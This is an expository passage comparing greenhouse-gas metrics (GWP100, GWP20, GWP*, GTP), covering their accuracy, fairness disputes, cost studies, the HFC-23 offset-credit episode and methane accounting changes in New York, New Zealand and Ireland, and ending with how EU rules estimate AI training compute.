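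A herd with slowly falling emissions scores zero under GWP* when 112 × E(t) equals 105 × E(t − 20), a fall of 6.25% over 20 years. In *Q&A*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Dwyer (2025) puts this decline at 3% a decade and reports that researchers and farming groups call the result "no additional warming". One 2021 study concluded on this basis that methane from American cattle had caused no additional warming since 1986, but the cattle's emissions still sustain the warming they had already caused.

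GWP* does not give methane a fixed weight, so it can't be used as an ordinary weighted sum. An extra tonne of methane counts as 112 tonnes of CO2 this year and as minus 105 tonnes in 20 years. If a government charged for these emissions at a constant carbon price, a farmer would pay for 112 tonnes now and get a refund for 105 later. At an interest rate of 3%, that is the same as paying for 54 tonnes today. If the carbon price also rose by 3% a year, the equivalent would be 7 tonnes.

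### How closely each rule follows temperature

The decay curves and temperature response above allow a rough test of each rule. Each one converts the new herd's methane into a stream of CO2 that should cause the same warming. The table shows the warming from that CO2 as a percentage of the warming from the methane, so 100% would be a perfect match. The calculation leaves out the weakening of carbon sinks.

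| Years after the herd starts | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTP100 | 4% | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| GWP100 | 27% | 32% | 46% | 95% |
| GWP* | 106% | 126% | 108% | 91% |

GWP100 understates the warming from a new herd three- to fourfold in the first two decades and is nearly right after a century. GWP* is much closer throughout, though a quarter too high after 20 years. GTP100 is far too low even in year 100. Most of the warming then comes from methane the herd emitted in the preceding decades, but GTP100 weights all of it as if it had been emitted a century earlier.

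For long-established sources, GWP100 errs in the other direction and overstates their effect. Cain and colleagues write that it does so fourfold, but that figure is just 28 divided by the 7 in their own formula. The curves provide a separate check. Over the next 40 years, each tonne of methane per year from a herd already 40 years old has the same effect as about 10 tonnes of CO2 per year. For a herd already 100 years old, the figure is about 3. GWP100's value of 28 is much too high in both cases, and GWP*'s value of 7 lies between the two figures. The IPCC, quoted by Dwyer, says that GWP100 overstates the effect of constant emissions by a factor of 3 to 4 and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of 4 to 5 over its first 20 years.

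Rogelj and Schleussner (2019) criticize GWP* in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, but they accept its physics, agreeing that the world's total emissions, added up with GWP*, are broadly proportional to warming. For warming to stay stable in their climate model, MAGICC6, methane emissions have to fall by about 10% over 20 years, somewhat more than the 6% that the GWP* formula implies.

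### The fairness objection

Rogelj and Schleussner object to using GWP* for individual countries because it compares each country's emissions with its own past emissions. A country that has long emitted a lot of methane can continue at nearly the same level and have almost none of it counted, while a country that starts from a low level has to account for every increase. They call this "grandfathering", the practice of granting future rights in proportion to past use.

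They used both rules to calculate methane emissions per person in 2015, in tonnes of CO2-equivalent. For GWP*, they used an early version in which both factors are 5 instead of 4 and 3.75.

| Country | GWP100 | GWP* |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 |
| United States | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Senegal | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The average person in Senegal accounts for about a tenth as much methane as the average New Zealander, but has higher emissions when measured with GWP*. The two researchers also worry that a country could use negative figures to justify emitting more CO2. They estimate that if New Zealand halved its methane emissions between 2015 and 2035, it would gain an allowance equal to 2.5 times its annual CO2 emissions.

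They also tried replacing each country's past emissions in the formula with an equal per-person share of the world's methane. New Zealand's figure then rose steeply, in some versions to more than 40 tonnes per person, five times its CO2 emissions. They would use GWP* only for the world as a whole, because the result depends so heavily on the starting level and each government could choose the level that suits it.

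Michelle Cain, Myles Allen and others who created GWP* reply that a measure of warming doesn't determine who should do what about it. Governments can use GWP* and still demand that countries with large herds undo some of their past warming. They can also compare methane emissions per person in tonnes of methane, without any conversion.

Cain and colleagues also point out that CO2 is treated the same way. A country that grew rich by burning coal and then cuts its CO2 emissions to zero counts as climate-neutral, although the warming it caused remains. In temperature terms, a slowly shrinking herd is in the same position. Rogelj and Schleussner regard the herd's warming as avoidable, since its owners could reduce it by emitting less. Cain and colleagues answer that the coal-burning country could also reduce its warming, by removing CO2 from the air, and that calling only one of these "avoidable"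 is a value judgement. However, the herd's warming persists because its owners keep emitting, while the coal-burning country's persists even though it has stopped.

The reply is convincing when people use GWP* to describe warming, but weaker when they use it as the unit of a cap. If every country had to bring its methane to zero on the GWP* scale, a country with a million cattle could still emit almost 94% as much methane 20 years later, while a country with none could never start a herd without offsetting it. Cain and colleagues accept that zero may be the wrong target for some countries, and that a fairer scheme would need different targets. But governments would then have to negotiate over past emissions before they could use GWP* to set a common limit.

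By 2025 the two sides agreed more about the science. Rogelj told Dwyer that the method is a good way to translate methane emissions into CO2 at any level, and that "the debate is on the application". Allen told her that people cannot learn what to do from a metric alone.

### The cost of meeting a temperature goal

Economists test a conversion rule by running a model twice with the same goal. In the first run, the mix of cuts can be whatever is cheapest in every year. In the second, the price of methane must stay at a fixed multiple of the price of CO2, such as 28. The second run can't be cheaper, and the difference is the cost of using the rule.

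The first run also produces its own conversion rule, the ratio between the two prices in each year. In 2001, Alan Manne and Richard Richels proposed using this ratio, which they calculated with a temperature goal and an economic model called MERGE. The resulting weights change over time, and later studies have measured how much money such weights save. Tanaka, Boucher and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effective implementation of the Paris Agreement using flexible greenhouse gas metrics*, calculated the ratio with ACC2, a simple model of the climate and the cost of cutting each gas. If the world warms to 2°C and stays there, methane's weight passes 28 after 2040, keeps rising until the temperature levels off in 2063, and then stays near its 50-year GWP. The weight is lower before 2040 because most of the methane emitted then will have broken down by the time the temperature limit starts to matter.

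Tanaka and colleagues found that keeping GWP100 throughout would make this path 1.4% more expensive than the cheapest mix, or between 0.6% and 2.5% more expensive under other assumptions. They cite a 2003 commentary by Brian O'Neill among the earlier studies that also found only a modest penalty for GWP100.

Harmsen and colleagues ran four models with two goals for 2100, corresponding to roughly 2.5°C and 2°C of warming. They compared each metric with a baseline that used an older version of GWP100, in which methane has a weight of 21. Some metrics can cost less than this baseline because it was not chosen to be the cheapest mix of emission cuts.

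| Rule | 2.5°C goal, average | 2°C goal, average | Range over models and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP20 | −0.3% | +0.5% | −5.7% to +2.6% |
| GTP100 | +22% | +33% | +5.6% to +90% |
| Time-varying GTP | −0.3% | +0.4% | −4.7% to +5.3% |

They also tested a rule of the Manne and Richels type in a version of MERGE. It saved 6.3% under the looser goal and 1.3% under the stricter one, but they had tuned the rule to that model and don't expect it to be the best in other models.

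Tripling methane's weight costs little because, at the carbon price of $50 used earlier, it adds only the methane repairs that cost between $1,400 and $4,000 per tonne. If the best weight is between the original and tripled values, some of these repairs are worth doing anyway, and the rest cost only somewhat more than the CO2 cuts they replace. With a weight of 4, companies would skip every repair above $200 per tonne, including many cheap ones, and would have to make up for it with expensive CO2 cuts.

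The large cost increases for GTP100 are partly due to the unusually low value of 0.4 that Harmsen and colleagues gave methane, using an early and simple method. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment has 4, and they expect that this higher value would reduce the cost. Tanaka and colleagues used the Fifth Assessment's method and still found that GTP100 adds more than 10% on every path they tried, except with a discount rate of 2%. So the increase is probably well below 33%, but it doesn't disappear. Very long horizons also raise costs. *Impact of the choice of emission metric on greenhouse gas abatement* (van den Berg, Hof and colleagues, 2015) found that a 500-year GWP adds about 20% in the IMAGE model, with a goal for 2100 between the two that Harmsen and colleagues used.

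### Weights that change over time

Van den Berg and colleagues found that the time-varying GTP didn't necessarily save money. This surprised them, because in theory a weight that rises as the target year approaches should do so. Harmsen and colleagues traced the result to two assumptions in IMAGE. Companies in that model can't foresee that methane's weight will rise, and they can increase their methane cuts each year by only 2.5% to 5% of what emissions would otherwise be. By the time the weight rises, it is too late to build up the cuts. The time-varying GTP is the cheapest rule in IMAGE when the limit on yearly increases is removed, and also in MESSAGE, a model with perfect foresight, where it saves up to 4.7%.

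Changing weights are more useful if the world first exceeds its temperature goal and later returns to it. The fastest way to lower the temperature near the end is to cut methane, and in the ACC2 model its best weight then briefly rises above the GWP20 value. On a path that returns to 1.5°C only by 2150, Tanaka and colleagues found these extra costs compared with the cheapest mix:

| Rule | Extra cost |
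|---|---|
| GWP20 throughout | 10.9% |
| GWP100 throughout | 4.0% |
| Switching between GWP100, GWP50 and GWP20 | 2.3% |
| Switching between six horizons, from 10 to 500 years | 0.5% |

The study recommends keeping GWP100 for the next few decades and reviewing it at the five-yearly stocktakes under the Paris Agreement. Among time horizons of 20, 50 and 100 years, 100 is the best starting point on every path. When the model also includes horizons of 200 and 500 years, one of those is the best starting point instead.

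### What the cost models assume

All these studies fix a temperature or forcing goal in advance and look for the cheapest way to reach it. They don't count harm along the way, so a rule that postpones methane cuts looks good even if it makes the intervening decades warmer. In the runs by Harmsen and colleagues, no rule raised peak warming by much more than 0.1°C, but the models assign no cost to that difference. They also leave out the cleaner air that early methane cuts can bring.

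Weighing the harm in every year against the cost of preventing it requires a different calculation. Tol, Berntsen and colleagues show in *Metrics for aggregating the climate effects of different emissions* that the GWP is a simplified version of this calculation, in which the weights reflect damage. The GTP corresponds to finding the cheapest way to meet a fixed limit. Because a cost study of that kind assumes the limit, it can't be used to decide whether a government should have one.

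The discount rate also affects the results. Tanaka and colleagues found GWP20 more expensive than GWP100 in every case but one, a steady 2°C path with a discount rate of 6%. They usually used a rate of 4%. Economists disagree about the right rate, for ethical reasons as much as technical ones.

The totals are also for the whole world, as if a single planner made every cut where it was cheapest, so they don't settle who should pay. A rule that changes global costs by 1% can still move a large share of the cuts from power stations to farms, or from one country to another. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier studies that found remarkable effects of this kind across regions and sectors.

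### Separate limits for groups of gases

Governments could avoid much of this dispute by setting one limit for short-lived gases and another for long-lived ones. Companies could trade within each group but not between groups. Cain and colleagues cite Denison (2019) as recommending that each gas be treated separately.

Each group would still need weights, but the time horizon would matter much less for the short-lived group. The refrigerant HFC-134a lasts about as long as methane, and its GWP is 51 times methane's over 20 years and 55 times over 100, but methane's weight relative to CO2 falls by two-thirds between the same horizons. The long-lived group would be less uniform, since sulphur hexafluoride's weight relative to CO2 rises by a third.

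The drawback of separate limits is lost flexibility. Suppose CO2 cuts cost $50 per tonne and a company can avoid methane for $1,000 per tonne. Under a common cap that gives methane a weight of 28, each tonne of methane avoided replaces CO2 cuts worth $1,400, so the company saves $400. Under separate limits, it gains nothing from avoiding more methane if it has already met its methane limit. If avoiding methane instead costs $5,000 per tonne, the company has to pay that to meet the methane limit, although the equivalent CO2 cuts would have cost $1,400.

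van Vuuren, Eickhout and colleagues, in *Long-Term Multi-Gas Scenarios to Stabilise Radiative Forcing*, give an idea of how much the other gases can contribute. In their model, cutting all greenhouse gases costs 40% less than reaching the same goal through CO2 alone. Separate limits would lose much less than that, because companies would still have to cut methane. In a model with perfect information they would lose nothing, since the planner could set each limit at the amount in the cheapest mix. The loss depends on how far regulators misjudge future costs, and the studies here don't measure it.

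Regulators also have to decide how strict each limit should be, which Cain and colleagues note takes some consistent measure across gases. A government that allows a little more methane and a little less CO2 is using an exchange rate between them, but it makes that trade once, when it sets the limits, and companies can't repeat it.

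## What happened when gases were traded and targets set in CO2-equivalents

The economic models assume that a company's only decision is which gas to cut. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some companies could also decide how much gas to make, and a few of them earned more from destroying gas than from their ordinary business. When cuts become difficult, governments can also change the conversion rule or the target.

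### HFC-23 credits

The protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let companies in developing countries earn credits by cutting emissions. Each credit stood for one tonne of CO2-equivalent and let a buyer in a developed country emit one tonne more than its limit. The designers expected most of the money to go into cleaner energy.

Much of it went instead to chemical plants that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon. For every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, a plant also produces 1.5 to 4 tonnes of an unwanted gas, HFC-23, which plants in developing countries used to release into the air. The CDM used a GWP100 of 11,700 for HFC-23, so a plant earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that 19 of these projects received 540 million credits between 2006 and mid-2015. Destroying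 HFC-23 earned about a third of all the credits in the programme. At the end of 2007, renewable energy made up 60% of the projects under way or planned, but only 28% of the expected credits.

Destroying the gas in a furnace cost about €0.25 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, and the credit sold for about €10. The price was high because European companies compared it with the cost of cutting their own CO2. *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2006) puts the price at 10 to 100 times the cost of most of the reductions.

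In 2005 a kilogram of HCFC-22, a refrigerant, sold for about €1.60. At a waste rate of 3%, making it also produced 30 grams of HFC-23. Destroying that HFC-23 cost €0.09 and earned 0.351 credits, worth €3.51. A plant could therefore earn twice as much from its waste as from its product, and could have made money even on refrigerant it couldn't sell. China then taxed the credits at 65%, which left €1.23 per kilogram of HCFC-22. Making refrigerant only for the credits was no longer profitable, but each kilogram sold still brought in about 70% more than it would have without credits, after the cost of destroying the HFC-23.

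### How the plants responded

The CDM's regulators had seen the danger, so they excluded new plants and capped the credits each existing plant could earn. The cap was based on the plant's highest yearly output in a reference period, multiplied by its lowest waste rate or 3%, whichever was lower. A plant with a peak output of 10,000 tonnes and a waste rate of 3% could earn 3.5 million credits a year. But the regulators announced the programme in 2003, and the reference period ran until the end of 2004. The plant could raise its cap by 351,000 credits a year, worth €3.5 million, for at least seven years if it made another 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2004 and kept up the higher output.

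Munnings and colleagues cite later work by Wara as evidence that plants did raise their output for this reason. The participating plants' output grew by 50% between 2002 and 2004, more than the 33% analysts had predicted. However, the analysts may simply have misjudged the market. They expected output in all developing countries to grow by a total of about 26,000 tonnes a year, but in China alone it grew by 40,000 to 50,000 tonnes a year during the 2000s.

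The waste rates are also ambiguous, but the credits probably did more to remove the plants' reason for reducing waste than to make them create it. At the twelve plants that Munnings and colleagues studied, waste rates already averaged 3.2% in 2002, before the owners knew about the credits. In the reference period, rates averaged 2.99%, almost exactly the permitted maximum, while one advanced plant in a developed country had reached 1.37%.

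The best evidence comes from comparing the same plants at different times. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it, and that the programme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that two plants had lower waste rates when no credits were available, and that several others had yearly output that matched the amount eligible for credits. Munnings and colleagues identified two plants, one in China and one in Mexico, that cut their monthly output to less than a quarter of its average once they reached their limit. Managers would naturally schedule maintenance for months when their plants can't earn credits, which could explain some of these drops in output, but not why a plant would waste more of its raw material in months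 when the waste earned money.

Something similar happened in Russia, where two plants earned credits under a related scheme with different rules. The plants generated HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another gas with a very high GWP, as waste. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that the plants generated far more of both gases after crediting began in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

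### What the credits did to total emissions

The furnaces destroyed HFC-23, so its emissions fell. In exchange, buyers of the credits could emit more CO2. This raised total emissions only if the plants received credits for gas they would not otherwise have released.

Munnings and colleagues tried to measure this for the twelve plants from 2006 to 2013 by comparing each plant's credit limit with three estimates of what it would have emitted without the programme. If the limit was higher than the estimate, the plant earned some credits for destroying gas it would not otherwise have emitted. If it was lower, the plant earned no credits for some of the gas it destroyed. The table shows the results in tonnes of HFC-23 for the rules as they probably worked in practice.

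| Assumed emissions without credits | Credited but not a real cut | Real cut but not credited | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Middle | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

In the middle case, about 14% of the credits did not represent real emissions cuts, but uncredited cuts slightly more than made up for them. Munnings and colleagues consider this the most likely outcome and conclude that a ban based only on excess credits is probably unfounded. Their estimates range from an increase in emissions of 147 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent to a decrease of 555 million. They reach the second figure by assuming that no plant manipulated its output.

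The middle case depends on a growth rate that one industry expert suggested for a typical plant, since the plants' real plans are unknown. Munnings and colleagues mention a check against monitoring reports, in which the plants had cut about 20% more than their credits covered. The conversion rule alone could explain the difference. In 2007 the IPCC raised HFC-23's GWP100 to 14,800, 26% more than the value used to calculate the credits, so the same tonnes of gas would count as a larger cut.

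### The weight and the baseline

Wara mainly blames the use of the GWP as an exchange rate. He accepts that the GWP makes sense as atmospheric chemistry, but objects to trading gases when the costs of cutting them differ so much. He thinks a future treaty should deal with each gas separately. Rich countries would pay the few HCFC-22 plants roughly what it costs to destroy the waste, and trading would cover only CO2.

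A more accurate weight would not have solved the problem. At €10 per credit, a weight of about 295 would have been enough to cover the cost of destroying HFC-23. The weight in use was 40 times as high, and newer scientific estimates were even higher.

Under a cap, the same weight would have given plants a reason to make as little HFC-23 as possible, because they would have needed allowances worth €117,000 for every tonne they released. The CDM rewarded extra gas because it paid plants for the difference from a baseline that depended on their own past output.

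Schneider therefore proposes a stricter baseline, which would not require changing the weight of 11,700. If the rules allowed a waste rate of only 1%, a kilogram of HCFC-22 would earn €1.17 in credits, less than its selling price, and producers would no longer profit from making refrigerant just for the credits.

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) doubts that the board issuing the credits could keep to stricter rules. Once a plant is running, the board can either issue credits, so that the owner destroys the gas, or refuse, so that the owner releases it. The board prefers the first, and because the owner knows this, he can profitably run a plant that would otherwise close. Calel thinks the most important reform is to make the board's threat to refuse credits believable. He suggests that if this fails, an international fund could pay for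 the destruction directly.

Calel's board ignores what the buyers do with the credits, though. Each credit lets someone emit another tonne of CO2, so issuing credits for a tonne of HFC-23 has no overall benefit for the climate, and a board that took this into account would have no reason to give in. The regulators did tighten the rules, and a later version assumed a waste rate of 1%.

By then, the largest group of buyers was about to stop buying these credits. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) restricted the use of credits from industrial gases in the EU's carbon market. According to IISD, a policy institute, the ban took effect on 1 January 2013, with a transition until 30 April for existing projects, and the EU imposed it because the credits created an incentive to produce more HCFC-22. The ban also covered credits for nitrous oxide from one stage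 of nylon production. New Zealand excluded HFC-23 credits from December 2012.

For a European company, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 abroad had once counted as cutting 11,700 tonnes of CO2 and now counted as nothing. This ended the incentive to make extra gas, but it also ended the payment for destroying it. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants would release about 112 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year if they left the programme and turned off their furnaces. In 2015 China showed some willingness to subsidise the plants that had taken part.

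### New York's climate law

New York's 2019 climate law required the state to cut its emissions by 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 and by 85% by 2050. Unusually, it also required the state to count emissions using GWP20 and to include those from producing and transporting imported fuels, even if they occurred elsewhere. Howarth and Jacobson explain that New York had banned large-scale fracking, a method of extracting gas from shale, in 2014, but continued to buy shale gas from Pennsylvania and other states. The lawmakers wanted New York to take responsibility for the methane that leaked there. California and Maryland also have laws that call for GWP20.

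On 26 May 2026 New York dropped both rules. It now uses GWP100 and no longer counts out-of-state emissions from imported energy, except those from imported electricity. Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State's Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026) compares the original method with the standard United Nations method, which is close to the new one. The table gives its figures in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The 1990 totals and the last row are derived from the other figures.

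| | Original method | UN method |
|---|---|---|
| Total in 1990 | 416 | 252 |
| Total in 2023 | 354 | 191 |
| Fall since 1990 | 14.8% | 24% |
| Cut still needed to reach 60% below 1990 | 53% | 47% |

The UN method gives a 2023 total 46% lower than the original method does, for the same actual emissions. The original method adds about 163 million tonnes to the 2023 total and almost exactly as much to the 1990 total, so both methods show a fall of about 60 million tonnes since 1990. That fall is a larger percentage under the UN method because the 1990 total is smaller.

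GWP20 accounts for only some of the 163 million tonnes, and Columbia Law School doesn't separate its share from that of the imported fuels. The two rules also interact. Burning a kilogram of methane in a New York boiler releases 2.75 kilograms of CO2. Suppose another 30 grams leaked from wells and pipelines in Pennsylvania. The original method gives methane a weight of 84, so the boiler's total is 5.3 kilograms of CO2-equivalent. Lowering the weight to 27.9 but still counting the leak reduces the total to 3.6 kilograms. Leaving out the leak reduces it to 2.75 kilograms, whatever methane's weight.

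The choice of method also affects which sectors stand out. In a comparison by Howarth and Jacobson, methane contributes very little when the state uses GWP100 and counts only emissions within its borders. Under the 2019 rules, natural gas, homes and commercial buildings all contribute much more. The state's 2022 climate plan, which followed those rules, emphasised using less gas. This comparison also changes both rules at once, so it can't show how far GWP20 alone would move buildings up the ranking.

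### Why New York changed its method

Governor Kathy Hochul said the changes would protect residents from higher energy costs. She also had a legal problem, because the law required regulations by the start of 2024 and she had shelved the planned "cap and invest" programme, under which polluters would have paid for their emissions. In October 2025 a court ordered the state to issue the regulations by February 2026 or ask the legislature to change the law. The state appealed, which suspended the order, and Hochul made the changes part of the budget negotiations.

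Ajasa and Garber (2026) report in *State Budget Thrashes Landmark Climate Law* that legislators had rejected the accounting change three years earlier. In March 2026, 67 scientists and engineers, including Howarth and Jacobson, asked Hochul to keep the original method. The legislature accepted the change after the budget had been delayed almost two months. Business groups welcomed the result, but Rachel Spector, a lawyer for the environmental groups that had sued, accused Hochul of "giving herself a grade inflation".

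The same bill replaced the 2030 target with a 60% cut by 2040 "to the maximum extent feasible and cost-effective", and postponed the regulations to the end of 2028. The 85% target for 2050 remains. Delay and cost would have been reasons to weaken the law whichever weight it used, so the changes are little evidence of whether GWP20 can work. The cap-and-invest programme never started, so no company in New York has had to trade methane against CO2 at 84 to 1.

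The new method may still affect emissions later. *New York Budget Amends the State's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the state has refused some air-pollution permits because they conflicted with its climate limits. Under the new method, the state may decide differently on permits it has refused or is still considering. Gas pipelines and gas-fired power stations will also appear to emit less when officials assess them.

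### New Zealand's methane target

New Zealand has a separate target for methane from living sources, mostly cattle and sheep. The target is a percentage cut in methane alone, so the government could not make it easier to meet by choosing a different weight for methane, and changed the percentage instead.

Until October 2025 the target for 2050 was a cut of 24 to 47% from 2017 levels. The Climate Change Commission, the government's adviser, had recommended raising the lower end to 35%. The government also asked an independent panel how large a cut would be enough for "no additional warming", meaning that the herds keep up the warming they already cause without adding to it. The panel answered 14 to 15%, assuming that other countries' efforts keep global warming below 2°C. According to Dwyer, the government then set the target at 14 to 24% and kept the separate goal of a 10% cut by 2030.

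The largest cut in the new target range equals the smallest cut in the old one. If emissions in 2017 were 100, the old target allowed 53 to 76 in 2050, and the new one allows 76 to 86.

The panel used the idea behind GWP* but not its formula, which would have been more lenient. The formula's condition of a 6.25% fall every 20 years comes to about 10% between 2017 and 2050. Rogelj and Schleussner found a 10% fall per 20 years in their climate model, which comes to about 16% over the same period, close to the panel's answer.

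In 2019 Michelle Cain, one of the scientists who created GWP*, warned that cutting New Zealand's methane by 24% would offset the warming from all its other emissions, so the country could declare itself climate-neutral almost at once. She called that "a free pass to all the other sectors". The separate targets prevent this, because the other gases still have to reach net zero by 2050 however much farmers cut methane.

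The new target has had no visible effect on New Zealand's emissions yet. It leaves the 2030 goal unchanged but changes how much methane farmers may emit after that. The panel's finding is probably not the only reason for the new target. Farming produces nearly half of the country's greenhouse gases, farming groups welcomed the decision, and a government that wanted to spare farmers could have lowered the target without a scientific argument about warming. The government also kept 24% as the upper end of the target, well above what the panel considered necessary.

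### Ireland and the scientists' statement

Ireland has to become climate-neutral by 2050, and its government sets emissions limits for successive five-year periods. In December 2024 Ireland's Climate Change Advisory Council proposed limits based on "temperature neutrality", which allows a sector to keep its contribution to warming at the present level. The Irish Times reported that the proposal was partly meant to reduce disruption from the 2050 commitment. Hannah Daly of University College Cork called it a free pass for high methane emissions from livestock.

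*Why are scientists worried about the new global methane rules* (Das, 2026) reports an estimate that the proposal would let Ireland emit another 9 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent between 2031 and 2035. In May 2026 the government had not yet decided on the proposal, but expected to do so by the summer.

On 21 May, 42 scientists and other academics, including the climate scientists Michael Mann and Johan Rockström, published a joint statement on such targets. Their main concern, according to University College Cork's *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane* (2026), is that countries and companies with high emissions may use GWP*, "temperature neutrality" and "no additional warming" to justify smaller methane cuts. The signatories accept the science behind GWP*, but share Rogelj and Schleussner's objection that such targets favour the countries that have emitted most.

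Paul Behrens of Oxford University, who co-wrote the statement, described a country that has emitted methane for decades and counts as climate-neutral once it emits slightly less. He compared it to a factory that pours slightly less sewage than before into a toxic river. The comparison fits the main complaint, since the country's methane continues to cause harm, but it also fits the defenders' point that the harm stops growing.

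The statement calls for the world to cut methane by 47 to 60% by 2050. New Zealand's target of 14 to 24% is far lower, but it applies only to living sources, while the world figure also includes leaks from coal mines, gas wells and landfills.

Supporters of the new targets argue that because the Paris Agreement limits temperature, a government should know how much its emissions change the temperature. Myles Allen, another creator of GWP*, told Dwyer that the world can stop warming without giving up livestock, as long as the sector's emissions fall. Cutting them faster than 3% per decade would undo some past warming. He also considers the livestock sector unsustainable globally, because animal numbers are still rising.

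Frank Mitloehner of the University of California, Davis, who promotes GWP* to farmers, rejects the charge that it lets them avoid making cuts. He points out that it makes any increase in emissions look much worse. The New York Times reported in 2022 that industry donations provided almost all of his research centre's funding. Mitloehner says he receives both public and private money. His argument is correct regardless of his funding, but it matters least in countries such as New Zealand and Ireland, which already have large herds and where governments are deciding how slowly the herds may shrink.

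Joeri Rogelj objects to changing the metric after governments have set their targets. They negotiated those targets with GWP100 in mind, and he told Dwyer that the targets "change meaning entirely" under another metric. He would accept GWP* in a policy designed around it from the start, such as one that gave every person in the world an equal methane allowance.

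## How training operations are counted, and what the rules say

Governments that disagree about how to weight methane mostly agree on how many tonnes they emit. For AI training, even the unweighted total is an estimate, because nobody counts 10^25 additions and multiplications individually. Developers estimate this total either from the design of the model or from the time their chips spent training it.

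### Estimating from the model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the parameters are the weights. With three inputs, the output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The computer multiplies each parameter by one input and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so passing one token forward through a model with P parameters takes about 2P operations.

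The model then predicts the next token, and the computer compares the prediction with the real one. In the backward pass, the computer goes through the layers from last to first and calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. To find how much a parameter w contributed, it multiplies the error at the layer's output by the input x and adds the result to a total for that parameter. It also multiplies the same error by w and sums the products to get the error at the layer's input, which it uses in the calculation for the preceding layer. Each parameter therefore requires two multiplications and two additions, so the backward pass takes about 4P operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that collects data on AI systems, uses the same two-to-one ratio between the backward and forward passes.

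The two passes together take 6P operations per token. For D tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to several unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. D counts tokens again each time they are repeated, so for another model, which was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, D is 10 trillion.

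The formula leaves out the step that changes the parameters. This step happens only once per batch, which can contain 16 million tokens, so it hardly affects the total. If a developer keeps some parameters fixed while training the rest, each fixed parameter needs four operations per token instead of six, because the computer doesn't have to calculate how to change it.

A larger omission is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the text, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Erben, Negele and colleagues measured the effect of this omission in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% apart. Only about 5% of that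 model's training used very long texts of 131,000 tokens.

The European Commission recommends the short formula for "large" models, which it defines as those with many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, that threshold is about 11,000 parameters, and every language model has far more. The Commission seems to have misread its source, a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, who compare one-twelfth of the text length with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. In a model with a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% to the total for texts of 8,000 tokens and about two-thirds for texts of 131,000. A developer who trained mainly on very long texts could follow the Commission's formula and still report far too few operations.

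### Why a multiply-add counts as two

AI chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, a fused multiply-add. Some software counts this as one operation, but chipmakers count it as two when they state a chip's peak performance. Epoch AI also counts it as two, so that estimates based on the model and estimates based on the chips use the same unit.

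Published figures often need converting. The designers of ResNet, an image-recognition network, reported 11.4 billion multiply-adds for each image in the forward pass. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis of the largest training runs up to that time, doubles this to 22.8 billion operations by counting each multiplication and addition separately, then triples the result to include the backward pass.

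A developer near a legal threshold might prefer to count a fused multiply-add as one operation, since that would halve the total. The Commission's formula rules this out because it uses a factor of 6, and counting that way would require a factor of 3.

### Estimating from the chips

The other estimate needs no information about the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips N by the training time L in seconds, the peak performance H of each chip and the utilisation U:

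C = N × L × H × U

The European Commission gives the example of a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours, or 1.33 billion chip-seconds, on H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the chips could have performed 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission writes 6.5 × 10^23).

That figure is probably too high. The model has one billion parameters, so by the formula 6 × P × D it would have needed about 110 trillion training tokens to reach it. The most that any other language model in the Commission's list used is 36 trillion, which would give a total of about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP and a utilisation of only 16%. The 370,000 hours may also include work that the short formula leaves out.

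Utilisation is usually the least certain input. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60% for language models, which would put the same run between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The peak has to match the number format. The 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast in FP8. If the developer had used FP8 for the same 370,000 hours at the same utilisation, the total would have doubled:

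| Format | Peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | FLOP in 370,000 hours | Hours to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 5.6 million |
| FP8 | 1,978 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million |

In practice the gain may be smaller, since delays between chips don't shrink just because the arithmetic is faster.

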